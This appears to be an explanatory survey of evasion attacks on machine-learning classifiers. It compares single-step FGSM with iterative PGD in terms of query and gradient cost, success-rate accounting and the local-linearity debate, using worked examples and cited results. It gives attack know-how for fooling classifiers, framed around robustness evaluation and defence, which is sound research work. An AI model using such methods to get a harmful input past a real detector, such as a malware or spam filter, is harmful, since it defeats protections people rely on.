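# One-shot and iterative evasion attacks on classifiers: simplicity, query cost and success rate

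## Evasion attacks and how they are compared

An evasion attack changes an input so that a trained machine-learning classifier mislabels it. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. Evasion happens while the classifier is in use and leaves the classifier itself unchanged, whereas poisoning tampers with its training. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first demonstrations of evasion against linear spam filters to 2004. Its survey also covers attacks on malware detectors, phishing detectors, face recognition and speech recognition.

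One-shot evasion attacks compute a single change to the input, while iterative attacks make many small changes and consult the classifier again after each. Iterative attacks usually succeed more often but use more resources. How much more depends on what is counted, which varies across published figures.

### A classifier, its loss and its gradient

Suppose a toy spam filter uses three features of a message, each a number between 0 and 1. It multiplies them by the weights 2, −3 and 1, adds the results into a score, and uses the logistic function to convert the score into a probability of spam. A spam message with the feature values 0.6, 0.2 and 0.3 gets a score of 1.2 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, which corresponds to a probability of 0.71. The filter labels anything above 0.5 as spam, so it classifies this message correctly.

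The loss grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct label. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The gradient holds one number per feature, the rate at which the loss rises as that feature rises. For this message, the loss is about 0.34 and the gradient is roughly (−0.58, 0.87, −0.29), so the loss grows if the first and third features fall and the second rises.

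An attacker who moves every feature by 0.2 in those directions gets feature values of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. The score drops to −0.3 and the probability to 0.43, so the filter lets the message through. Moves of 0.1 would have lowered the probability only to 0.57, and the attack would have failed. The break-even move size is 0.15.

A neural network has thousands of features or more, and its gradient depends on the input, but the procedure is the same. A forward pass computes the output, and a backward pass then computes the gradient.

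### What the attacker may change and see

The limit of 0.2 in the example is a perturbation budget, the largest change that the attacker may make to any single feature. It is usually written as the Greek letter epsilon. In an image, no pixel value may change by more than epsilon. Some studies instead limit the overall length of the change or the number of features changed.

Attack budgets can be compared directly only when they use the same pixel scale. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used a budget of 0.3 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they used a budget of 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. On the 0-to-1 scale, the CIFAR-10 budget is about 0.03, a tenth of the MNIST budget.

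Requiring a small change is sensible for pictures because it keeps the image looking the same to a person. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that altered malware must instead keep its malicious behaviour. The classifier's vectors of numbers make up its feature space, and the real programs or documents make up the problem space. A vector is realisable only if it corresponds to a real object that still works.

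Attackers also differ in what they know. With white-box access the attacker has the classifier's parameters and can compute gradients directly. With black-box access the attacker does not have them. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, divide black-box attacks by what the attacker has to work with:

- the probabilities that the target returns for each query, a query being one input submitted and one answer received;
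- only the label that it returns;
- a substitute model, on which the attacker computes a perturbation in the hope that it will also fool the target. Success of this kind is called transfer.

Carlini and colleagues justify giving attackers white-box access in tests, even though it may look unfair. They cite a principle from cryptography that a defence should hold up even when the adversary knows how it works.

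The best-known defence is adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacked inputs with their correct labels. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) replaced 16 of the 32 images in every training batch with attacked versions, computed against the current state of the network. Every training step therefore includes the computation needed to run the attack.

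### Three meanings of "one-shot"

"One-shot" can mean that an attack computes a single gradient, sends the target a single query, or ends with a single altered object. An attack can easily meet one of these definitions without meeting the others.

Researchers normally use "single-step" to refer to the number of gradients an attack computes. Kurakin and colleagues define one-step methods as those that produce their candidate image "after computing only one gradient", and iterative methods as those that apply many gradient updates.

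The query count is the number of inputs an attacker submits to the target classifier. An attacker who has a copy of the classifier, or a reasonable substitute, can compute a thousand gradients on it without querying the target, then submit one input.

The number of finished files barely distinguishes one evasion attack from another, because nearly every attack ends in a single image or file and the attacker discards the intermediate versions. An attack that needs "only one file" may still have taken a lot of work to produce.

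In an experiment in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), researchers computed adversarial images on an image classifier called Inception and then showed them to the classifier through a phone camera. A large fraction still fooled it. If making one of these images took ten gradient steps, the attack would be iterative in how it computes the image, but the attacker would only need to show that image to the camera once.

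An attack that uses only one gradient can still take many queries. If an attacker on the toy spam filter sees only the probability it returns, they can estimate the gradient with one query for the original message and one for each of three slightly nudged versions. The attacker then makes a single change and submits the result, for a total of five queries. The same procedure takes 786 queries on a digit image of 784 pixels. Dong and colleagues describe an attack called ZOO that also estimates gradients one coordinate at a time, but uses them in an iterative search.

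| Attack on a 784-pixel image | Gradients | Queries to the target | Objects delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step on the attacker's own copy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten steps on the attacker's own copy | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| One step, gradient estimated through queries | 1 | 786 | 1 |

### Counting successes

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under a named attack. The attack's success rate equals one minus robust accuracy if every misclassified test input counts as a success, but papers divide by different totals. Dong and colleagues count only the inputs that the classifier got right before the attack. *AttackBench*, a benchmark of attack methods by Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), divides by the whole dataset, so an input that was already misclassified counts as a success without any change.

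Comparing success rates from papers that use different denominators can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier that labels 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. At a budget of 8, its accuracy falls to 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the standard single-step attack, and to 50.0% under seven steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard iterative attack, which keeps the image within the budget after every step. PGD is the stronger attack, but its success rate can look lower if the two rates use different denominators. FGSM scores 43.9% as a share of all images, while PGD scores about 42.7% as a share of the images classified correctly before the attack, assuming that it corrects no existing mistakes.

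Mismatched budgets do the same damage. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, ran FGSM and a 20-step PGD on one small MNIST classifier:

| Budget | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 97.67% | 97.58% | 0.09 |
| 0.05 | 95.03% | 93.90% | 1.13 |
| 0.10 | 84.62% | 75.14% | 9.48 |
| 0.15 | 60.20% | 32.47% | 27.73 |
| 0.20 | 27.89% | 6.02% | 21.87 |
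| 0.30 | 1.72% | 0.41% | 1.31 |

FGSM at 0.20 leaves the classifier with a lower accuracy than PGD at 0.15, although PGD lowers accuracy more at every budget in the table. The last column shows that iteration helps mainly at intermediate budgets, because neither attack achieves much at the smallest budget and both succeed on almost every input at the largest. Depending on the budget, the two attacks differ by a tenth of a point or by 28 points. These results come from one small network, and the budget at which the gap is largest will not carry over to others, but the variation is a good reason to ask for the whole curve of accuracy against budget, as both Dong and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues do.

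Some attacks have no fixed budget and look for the smallest change that works, which for the toy message is 0.15 per feature. Their usual measure is the mean or median size of this change. The median is the budget at which half of the attacks succeed, so it gives only one point on the curve of success rate against budget.

### Counting costs

The natural unit for measuring the computation in a white-box attack is the gradient computation, which takes one forward and one backward pass. FGSM needs one and a 20-step PGD needs 20. The number of steps often understates the total, though, because many attacks restart from several random points and keep the best result. The most computationally intensive attack that Mądry and colleagues ran on their MNIST classifier took 100 steps with 20 restarts, or about 2,000 gradient computations per image. Other methods tune their own settings as they run,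 which adds passes that the step count leaves out.

*AttackBench* gives every attack the same limit on forward and backward passes through the model. It counts each pass as a "query", so computing one gradient takes two queries. An attack may use 2,000 of these queries without contacting anyone else's system, unlike queries to an online service, which the operator could notice or charge for.

A finer measure is the step at which the classifier first misclassifies each input. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) reports this for a 20-step PGD attack at a budget of 0.1. On a classifier without adversarial training, failures were concentrated right after the first update, which suggests that the later steps added little. On an adversarially trained classifier at the same budget, some inputs failed early and others were still classified correctly after many steps.

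### From costly optimisation to one step and back

The early attacks on deep networks were iterative. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it a chosen wrong label. They used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation method, to minimise a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the wrong label. The right weight differed from image to image, so they had to search for it, running a new optimisation for each weight they tried. The method found adversarial images for every sample they tested, but the computation it required made large experiments awkward.

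Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced FGSM as a fast alternative to L-BFGS. FGSM computes one gradient and moves every feature by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss, as in the spam example. They wanted speed largely for defence, since L-BFGS had been too slow to run inside a training loop. FGSM also changed the question from how small a change can fool the classifier to how much damage a given budget allows.

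Iterative attacks returned in 2016 with the basic iterative method, which repeats the FGSM step with a small step size and keeps the result within the budget. Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel by one unit per step and used 20 steps for a budget of 16, which takes far less computation than a nested optimisation. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues made PGD with random starting points the basis of both their attacks and their adversarial training. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) still describes PGD as the standard reference attack for budgets of this kind.

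FGSM is still used. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) makes it the main gradient-based test in a security score, and gives as a reason that it needs little computation.

### Why defenders need the comparison

A successful attack proves that a classifier has a weakness, but an attack may fail only because it searched poorly. *RobustBench* (2020), a benchmark of defended classifiers, therefore treats measured accuracy under attack as an upper bound on the true figure, since the test cannot rule out a better attack that would lower it.

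Accuracy under a single-step attack can be a very loose upper bound on accuracy under stronger attacks. Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier on single-step adversarial examples. At a perturbation budget of 4, it kept 74.0% accuracy under a single-step attack but only 7.5% under the iterative version of the same attack.

Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier paper that tested its defence only with FGSM and reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 already lets an attacker turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier can label better than by guessing. The reported accuracy was therefore high because the attack was weak.

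Carlini and colleagues therefore accept FGSM as part of a test, but not as the only attack. They also compare single-step and iterative attacks to check the test itself. An iterative attack can do anything a single-step attack can, so if it does worse at the same budget, somebody probably ran it incorrectly.

Implementation faults are common enough that an attack's name alone does not show how strong a test was. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) reports that APGD, an iterative attack, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another, on a scale where 100% means matching the best result of all the attacks tested.

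Not every evaluator runs the full attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) cut its attacks from 100 steps to 40 and tested only a quarter of the images because computing power was limited. The paper acknowledges that some borderline inputs survive as a result, which makes the classifiers look slightly safer than they would under the full attack.

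## The single-step attack and the linearity argument

FGSM comes from treating the loss as a linear function of the input. Let x be the input, L(x) its loss, g the gradient at x, and δ the change that the attacker makes. For n features, the linear approximation is

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The budget restricts every δᵢ to the range from −ε to ε. Each feature has its own term and limit, so the attacker can choose each δᵢ separately. The term gᵢδᵢ reaches its maximum, ε|gᵢ|, when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and size ε. The best change under the approximation is therefore δ = ε · sign(g), which is FGSM. It raises the approximated loss by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient values.

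The attack ignores the size of each gradient value. A pixel that barely affects the loss moves as far as one that affects it strongly, because each pixel has its own limit and moving one less would not let another move more. As Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) explain in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, if the limit is instead on the overall length of the change, the best direction is the gradient itself, so each pixel moves in proportion to its gradient value.

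### Where one step is exactly right

The approximation gives the true optimum for logistic regression, the kind of classifier used in the toy spam filter. The filter's score is linear, so no change within the budget of 0.2 lowers the spam message's score more than the attack in that example did. The loss is a curved function of the score, but it always rises as the score falls, so the change that gives the lowest score also gives the highest loss.

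The linear approximation underestimates the loss after the attack, predicting 0.69 when the actual loss is 0.85. But FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, and for a spam message these are opposite to the signs of the weights, whatever the message's feature values. A second gradient computed after the first step would have the same signs, so iteration gains nothing.

Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated this on a logistic regression model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. The model misclassified 1.6% of unaltered digits and 99% of digits attacked with FGSM at a budget of 0.25.

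The guarantee fails even for a linear model if it has three or more classes. The model has one set of weights per class, and its gradient mixes them in proportions that depend on the current class probabilities. Those probabilities change as the input moves, so some of the gradient's signs can flip partway, and computing the gradient a second time can help.

### From linear models to deep networks

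Goodfellow and colleagues extended the reasoning to deep networks with an argument that has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Near a given input, a neural network behaves almost like a linear function.
2. In a linear function of many features, tiny changes to the features add up to a large change in the output.
3. One step along the signs of the gradient should therefore be enough to fool the network.

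The claim that networks are nearly linear is based on how people design them. The most common building block, the ReLU, passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Designers favour nearly linear parts because they make networks easier to train. For the same reason, designers usually keep even networks built from S-shaped functions operating on the straight middle part of the curve.

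### How small changes add up

Suppose the weights of a linear model have an average size of 0.1 and the budget is 0.01. Each feature can then shift the output by 0.001 on average. With 10 features the total shift is 0.01, and with 1,000 features it is 1.0, although no single feature has moved further than before. A shift of 1.0 would get the toy spam message past its filter.

Random changes of the same size have far less effect because their contributions mostly cancel. With 1,000 features, random signs typically shift the output by about 0.03. A classifier can therefore withstand random noise of the same size as a successful attack. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, still explains the attacker's advantage in high dimensions this way.

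Tanay and Griffin (2016) objected in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that the unaltered output is also a sum over features. If weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, the output grows with the number of features just as fast as the shift an attacker can cause. They tested this by training linear classifiers on 3s and 7s at 28 × 28 pixels and on the same digits enlarged to 200 × 200. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. To get 99% of the digits misclassified, an attacker needed changes with an overall length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. That is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so having 51 times as many pixels barely helped the attacker.

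Simon-Gabriel and colleagues reached a different result for neural networks. Training usually starts with weights whose size is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of inputs, which keeps the output on the same scale for small and large images. The attacker's shift then grows with the square root of the number of features, more slowly than in the 2014 argument, but the normal output does not grow. The table shows the shift at a budget of 0.01 under each assumption.

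| Features | Attack, weights fixed at 0.1 | Random signs, weights fixed at 0.1 | Attack, weights of size 1/√n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

They also checked whether this pattern holds after training. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained a convolutional network at each size. The sum of the absolute gradient values still grew with the square root of the number of features, and vulnerability grew with it, while accuracy on unaltered images stayed the same. Strong enough adversarial training removed the effect.

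The two experiments probably disagree because the classifiers use their inputs differently. Tanay and Griffin's linear weights look like an average 3 minus an average 7. A real 3 already lines up with those weights, so its score adds up across pixels, as the attack's effect does. A neural network's starting weights are unrelated to the images, so most contributions to its normal output cancel, while the attacker's do not. High dimension therefore helps the attacker much more against an untrained network than against the linear classifier, and the trained networks still resembled untrained ones in this respect.

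Tanay and Griffin also built a case in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Their images had 10,000 pixels. The left half was noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the noise, so an attacker has to turn the right half grey to reach the boundary, and a person would then also be unsure of the class. One step is still the best attack because the classifier is linear, but it needs a budget of about 0.5, so linearity doesn't guarantee that a small budget is enough.

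### The original results

Goodfellow and colleagues reported these results for FGSM in 2014. The error rates are shares of the attacked test images.

| Classifier | Data | Budget | Error rate | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
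| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The shallow softmax model is a linear classifier for ten classes. A maxout network is a deeper model in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. An RBF network responds only to inputs close to a stored pattern, which makes it strongly non-linear.

The MNIST results fit the linear explanation, since the linear model failed most often and the RBF network least often. The RBF network's confidence when it was wrong was also almost zero. However, it was a weak classifier even on unaltered digits, where its average confidence was only 60.6%.

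The budgets were large. On MNIST, 0.25 is a quarter of the pixel range, which Goodfellow and colleagues justified by noting that nearly every pixel is either ink or blank. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to rescaled images, so it cannot be compared directly with the later standard of 8 out of 255. One step was often enough, but they gave no results for an iterative attack at the same budgets, so their results do not show how many of the surviving images a longer search would have broken.

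### Testing whether networks are locally linear

The 2014 paper examined linearity directly on one image of a 4. As the image moved along the FGSM direction, the network's score for each of the ten digits traced a few straight segments. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) reprints similar evidence for CIFAR-10, in the form of two-dimensional slices of the space around randomly chosen images. One axis is the gradient direction and the other is a random direction, and the class boundaries inside the budget look roughly straight. However, each slice shows only two directions out of thousands, and a straight boundary does not prove that the gradient is constant.

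ReLU networks allow an exact test of the linearity argument. A ReLU network is exactly linear as long as none of its ReLUs switches between passing its input through and outputting zero. The input space therefore splits into regions where the network is linear, and the slope changes at each border.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, introduced ExactLine, an algorithm that finds every linear-region border on a straight line between two inputs. It works layer by layer, calculating where each ReLU's input crosses zero. They applied it to lines from test images to FGSM versions that the network misclassified, and to lines from test images to versions with random changes of the same size.

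If the linear explanation held in its strictest form, an image and its FGSM version would lie in the same linear region of the network. Sotoudeh and Thakur found many regions between the two. For normally trained networks on one of their two datasets, the FGSM direction crossed a median of 1.36 times as many regions per unit of distance as a random direction. The ratio ranged from 0.99 to 1.76 for the middle half of the images, so for about a quarter of the images the FGSM direction crossed no more regions than a random one.

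Sotoudeh and Thakur concede that this test is stricter than the argument requires. FGSM would still work well if the line crossed many regions whose slopes were almost equal. They therefore compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients in the regions along the line, and found an average error of more than 250%. They concluded that the linear approximation is poor in these regions and that the basic assumption of the linear explanation is false.

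That conclusion is convincing for the strict linearity assumption, but it is weaker evidence against the attack. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, and a gradient can change a lot in length without changing any of its signs. In the toy spam filter, the loss gradient roughly doubles between the original message and the attacked one, an error of about 99%, and FGSM is still exactly optimal. Every FGSM image in the experiment had also fooled its network. One step can evidently succeed where the network is far from linear, although a better direction may have existed.

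Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) found the same contrast between directions in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. On 512 CIFAR-10 images, with changes limited to 8/255, the loss differed from its linear approximation much more for FGSM changes than for random ones. This was true both for a normally trained network and for one trained against PGD.

### Many small kinks can still make a nearly straight line

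Theoretical work on networks with random weights explains how a network with very many linear regions can still be vulnerable to a single gradient step. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved that one such step flips the output of two-layer networks with random weights with high probability.

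The linearity argument for smooth networks depends on the sizes of the output, the gradient and the curvature, which measures how fast the gradient changes. For an input with d features and a length of √d, the output is typically around 1, the gradient has a length that does not depend on d, and the curvature is only around 1/√d. A step of a few units is therefore enough to change the sign of the output, while the gradient stays almost constant until the step is comparable to the length of the input. An input with 10,000 features has a length of 100, so the attacker needs to move it by only a few per cent of its length.

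The slope of a ReLU network changes abruptly at the borders between its linear regions, so its curvature is undefined there. Bubeck and colleagues handled very small distances separately and proved the same result for ReLU networks with sufficiently more neurons than input features, but not exponentially many. Each neuron supplies only a small part of the gradient, so crossing one border changes the gradient very little. The number of regions therefore does not determine whether one step will work.

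Later proofs cover more realistic designs. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result to fully connected networks with several layers. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved it for convolutional networks of fixed depth, with a probability of at least 95%. Their proof excludes ReLUs but allows smooth versions of them. The core of it is short:

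- The output at the starting point is no larger than some number a.
- The gradient there has a length of at least C.
- Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3.
- The output therefore falls by at least 2C/3 per unit of distance, so moving 2a/C lowers it by at least 4a/3. This is more than a, and the sign flips.

These theorems cover a close variant of FGSM that limits the overall length of the change and uses the gradient itself rather than its sign. More importantly, they describe networks before training, and training can change how steady the gradient is.

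### Small budgets and large budgets

One defense of the linear approximation is that it only has to hold inside the budget. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025), a paper on removing learned material from language models, bounds the approximation's error for smooth losses. The highest loss inside the budget differs from the linear prediction by at most β/2 × d × ε², where d is the number of features and β limits how quickly the gradient can change.

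The predicted gain in loss from FGSM grows in proportion to ε, while the possible error grows in proportion to ε². With 1,000 features, gradient values that average 0.1 in size, and β = 2, the predicted gain at ε = 0.01 is 1.0 and the possible error is 0.1, so FGSM must be close to the best attack. At ε = 0.1 both are 10, and the bound no longer guarantees anything.

ReLU networks are not smooth, so the bound does not strictly apply to them, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion observed similar behaviour. They took FGSM changes at a fixed budget and reset a growing share of the pixels to their original values. The linear approximation improved as the overall length of the change shrank, even though the remaining pixels were still changed by the same amount. This matches the formula, in which d × ε² is the squared length of an FGSM change.

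Simon-Gabriel and colleagues provide the best evidence that real networks are close enough to linear at small budgets. At 0.5% of the pixel range, the average size of the gradient almost completely determined how vulnerable their CIFAR-10 networks were to PGD. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8 out of 255 is about six times larger, so their result does not show that the linear approximation still holds at that size. The ExactLine findings also do not establish a single budget at which it breaks down.

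### Measuring linearity in trained networks

Later researchers measured local linearity directly, mostly so they could train networks to be more locally linear. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) uses the largest gap between the actual loss and its linear approximation anywhere inside the budget. If that gap is γ, FGSM reaches a loss at most 2γ below the highest loss possible within the budget.

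On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255, the measured gap γ was around 10 in networks trained against attacks of one or two steps, and around 0.1 in networks trained against four steps or more. A classifier that guesses uniformly among ten classes has a loss of 2.3, so a gap of 0.1 leaves FGSM close to optimal, while a gap of 10 makes the guarantee useless. Local linearity therefore depends heavily on how a network is trained, and is risky to assume for neural networks in general.

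Andriushchenko and Flammarion used a measure that takes less compute, called gradient alignment. It is the cosine of the angle between the gradient at the original image and the gradient at a random point inside the budget, so it equals 1 if the two gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. An untrained ResNet-18, a common image network, scored 0.85 on CIFAR-10, which fits the theorems on random weights. Training against FGSM could lower the score to 0.04.

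Gradient alignment tests random points, and the ExactLine results suggest that the loss can look more linear at these points than along the direction an attacker would take. Qin and colleagues instead searched for the worst point, which took 50 gradient steps per measurement. ELLE, a 2024 method described in *SORA* (2026), doesn't use gradients. It picks two random points inside the budget and a third on the line between them, then checks whether the loss at the third point equals the average of the losses at the other two, weighted by its position on the line. This takes only three forward passes, but it also relies on random points.

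Qin and colleagues then trained networks with a penalty on γ. If linearity makes a simple attack nearly optimal, a stronger attack should gain less on these networks. Accuracy on a network trained with the penalty was 3.1 percentage points lower under their strongest attack than under their weakest, compared with 8.0 points lower on a similar adversarially trained network. Even the weakest attack took more than one step, so this comparison supports the principle but does not measure FGSM itself.

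These networks were also more robust to the strongest attack, which fits poorly with the idea that too much linearity causes adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) similarly objects that less linear classifiers have not turned out to be more robust. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, see no consensus on the cause and propose that the main one may be superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons.

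One can choose between single-step and iterative attacks without resolving that dispute. If the loss were linear throughout the perturbation budget, PGD would end at the same point as FGSM and succeed equally often. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) treats the higher success rate of iterative attacks as evidence that local non-linearity matters.

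## Why repeated small steps succeed more often

If the loss is not linear within the perturbation budget, its gradient can change as the input moves away from the original. FGSM uses only the gradient at the original input, while an iterative attack recomputes the gradient at each step and can change direction.

### The basic iterative method

The basic iterative method follows this rule:

x₀ = x

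xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ))

Here x is the original input, xₜ is the input after t steps, and gₜ is the gradient of the loss at xₜ. Each step moves each feature by the step size α. If a feature has moved more than ε from its original value, clipping returns it to the nearest allowed value. Clipping also keeps pixels within their valid range. With a single step of size ε, the method is the same as FGSM.

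*Adversarial examples in the physical world* moved each pixel by one unit per step and set the number of steps for a budget of ε to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps for a budget of 8 and 20 for a budget of 16. This lets every pixel reach the edge of the budget without much computation, but it leaves few extra steps for a pixel that starts in the wrong direction. At a budget of 16, a pixel that moves the wrong way for its first three steps needs 19 more to reach the opposite limit, and only 17 remain.

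### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same update but usually starts from a random point inside the budget. Projection means moving to the nearest allowed point. When the budget applies to each feature separately, this is the same as clipping. When the budget limits the overall length of the change, projection shrinks the change until it fits. The method is called "descent" even though the attack raises the loss, because raising the loss is the same as minimising its negative.

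Restarts are useful because each run starts at a random point and so can take a different path. An image counts as misclassified if any run succeeds.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by up to 8 in either direction and used steps of 2. Seven such steps move a pixel by at most 14, slightly less than the 16 between its lowest and highest allowed values. Twenty steps add up to as much as 40, so a pixel that starts at the wrong end can cross the whole range.

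### A worked example

Suppose a classifier has two features, a and b, and the attacker may set each anywhere between −1 and 1. The loss is 2a + b − 3ab, and the original input is (0, 0), where the loss is 0.

The gradient is (2 − 3b, 1 − 3a), which is (2, 1) at the start. Both components are positive, so FGSM uses its whole budget to move to (1, 1). The linear approximation gives a loss of 3 there, but the term −3ab cancels the entire gain, so the actual loss is 0, the same as at the start.

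The basic iterative method with steps of 0.25 takes a different path:

| Step | a | b | Loss | Signs of the gradient at this point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +, + |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.56 | +, + |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | +, − |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.19 | +, − |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 2.00 | +, − |
| 5 | 1 | −0.25 | 2.50 | +, − |
| 6 | 1 | −0.50 | 3.00 | +, − |
| 7 | 1 | −0.75 | 3.50 | +, − |
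| 8 | 1 | −1 | 4.00 | +, − |

Raising b increases the loss only while a is below 1/3. By the second step a has passed that point, and the new gradient points towards lower b. From the fifth step, clipping holds a at 1 while b keeps falling. The attack ends at (1, −1), where the loss is 4, the highest possible within the budget.

The same loss shows why restarts help. It has a second, lower peak at (−1, 1), where the loss is 2. A run that starts at (−0.5, 0.8) climbs to that peak and stays there. With very small steps, about 35% of random starting points lead to the lower peak. If the classifier makes a mistake only when the loss exceeds 3, those runs fail. Three independent random starts all end at the lower peak only about 4% of the time.

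Gradients in real networks also change direction during an attack. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* compared successive gradients on two adversarially trained networks that classify small pictures of clothing, using steps of a quarter of the budget. Early in the attack, the average cosine between successive gradients was 0.76 on one network (an angle of about 41 degrees) and 0.20 on the other (about 79 degrees). However, the network whose gradients turned more was harder to fool, so a turning gradient does not guarantee that the attack is making progress.

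Mądry and colleagues found that some adversarial perturbations pointed overall against the gradient at the original image, which an FGSM perturbation cannot do.

### How much iteration gained on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues reported that FGSM caused an error rate of 63% to 69% on ImageNet at budgets from 2 to 32, while the iterative least-likely-class method exceeded 99%. Both figures include the roughly 22% of images that the network misclassified without any attack.

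The least-likely-class method differs from FGSM in its goal as well as its number of steps. Each step moves the image towards the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability for the original image. Some of ImageNet's thousand classes are very similar, so an ordinary attack may only make the network mislabel one breed of sled dog as another. Aiming for the least likely class produces more serious mistakes.

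Their other results can separate the effect of the attack's goal from that of iteration. The table gives the accuracy of Inception v3, without adversarial training, at four perturbation budgets on the 0-to-255 pixel scale.

| Attack | Goal | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step (FGSM) | Away from the correct class | 40.7% | 39.0% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
| One step | Towards the least likely class | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
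| Iterative | Away from the correct class | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Iterative | Towards the least likely class | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

The FGSM row comes from a network with less training, but its accuracy on unaltered images was 76.8%, compared with about 78% for the others, a difference too small to change the pattern. At a budget of 16, iteration alone lowers accuracy by about 11 points and the new goal alone by about 7, but the two together lower it by 36. The headline comparison of 63–69% with 99% therefore overstates the effect of iteration alone. The 99% result also depends on a large budget, since the least-likely-class method still left 23.3% accuracy at a budget of 2.

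Counting only a network's first guess understates the advantage of iteration, because the extra steps also push the correct class further down the network's ranking. In a test on 1,000 images at a perturbation budget of 16, FGSM caused a 65% error rate and the basic iterative method 78%. When Kurakin and colleagues counted an error only if the correct class was missing from the network's five best guesses, the rates were 46% and 76%.

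Single-step attacks can outperform iterative ones at very large budgets. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, the basic iterative method did better than FGSM, a single-step method, below a budget of about 48, then stopped improving. The classifier's accuracy under FGSM stayed roughly level up to a budget of 32 and fell almost to zero by 128. By then the noise had also made the pictures unrecognisable to people, so this hardly counts as a successful attack.

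### Diminishing returns

The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, which takes a single step, to 50.0% under seven PGD steps, and to 45.8% under 20. FGSM therefore reduced accuracy by 31.2 points, about three-quarters of the 41.5-point reduction from 20 PGD steps.

They tested their adversarially trained MNIST network with longer attacks and restarts, at a budget of 0.3:

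| Attack | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

One gradient caused only a third of the total accuracy loss here, so the single-step result was a poorer guide to the strongest attack's result than on CIFAR-10. Returns still diminished quickly. The last 1,200 gradients per image lowered accuracy by 1.1 points, less than half of the additional drop between FGSM and the first 40-step run.

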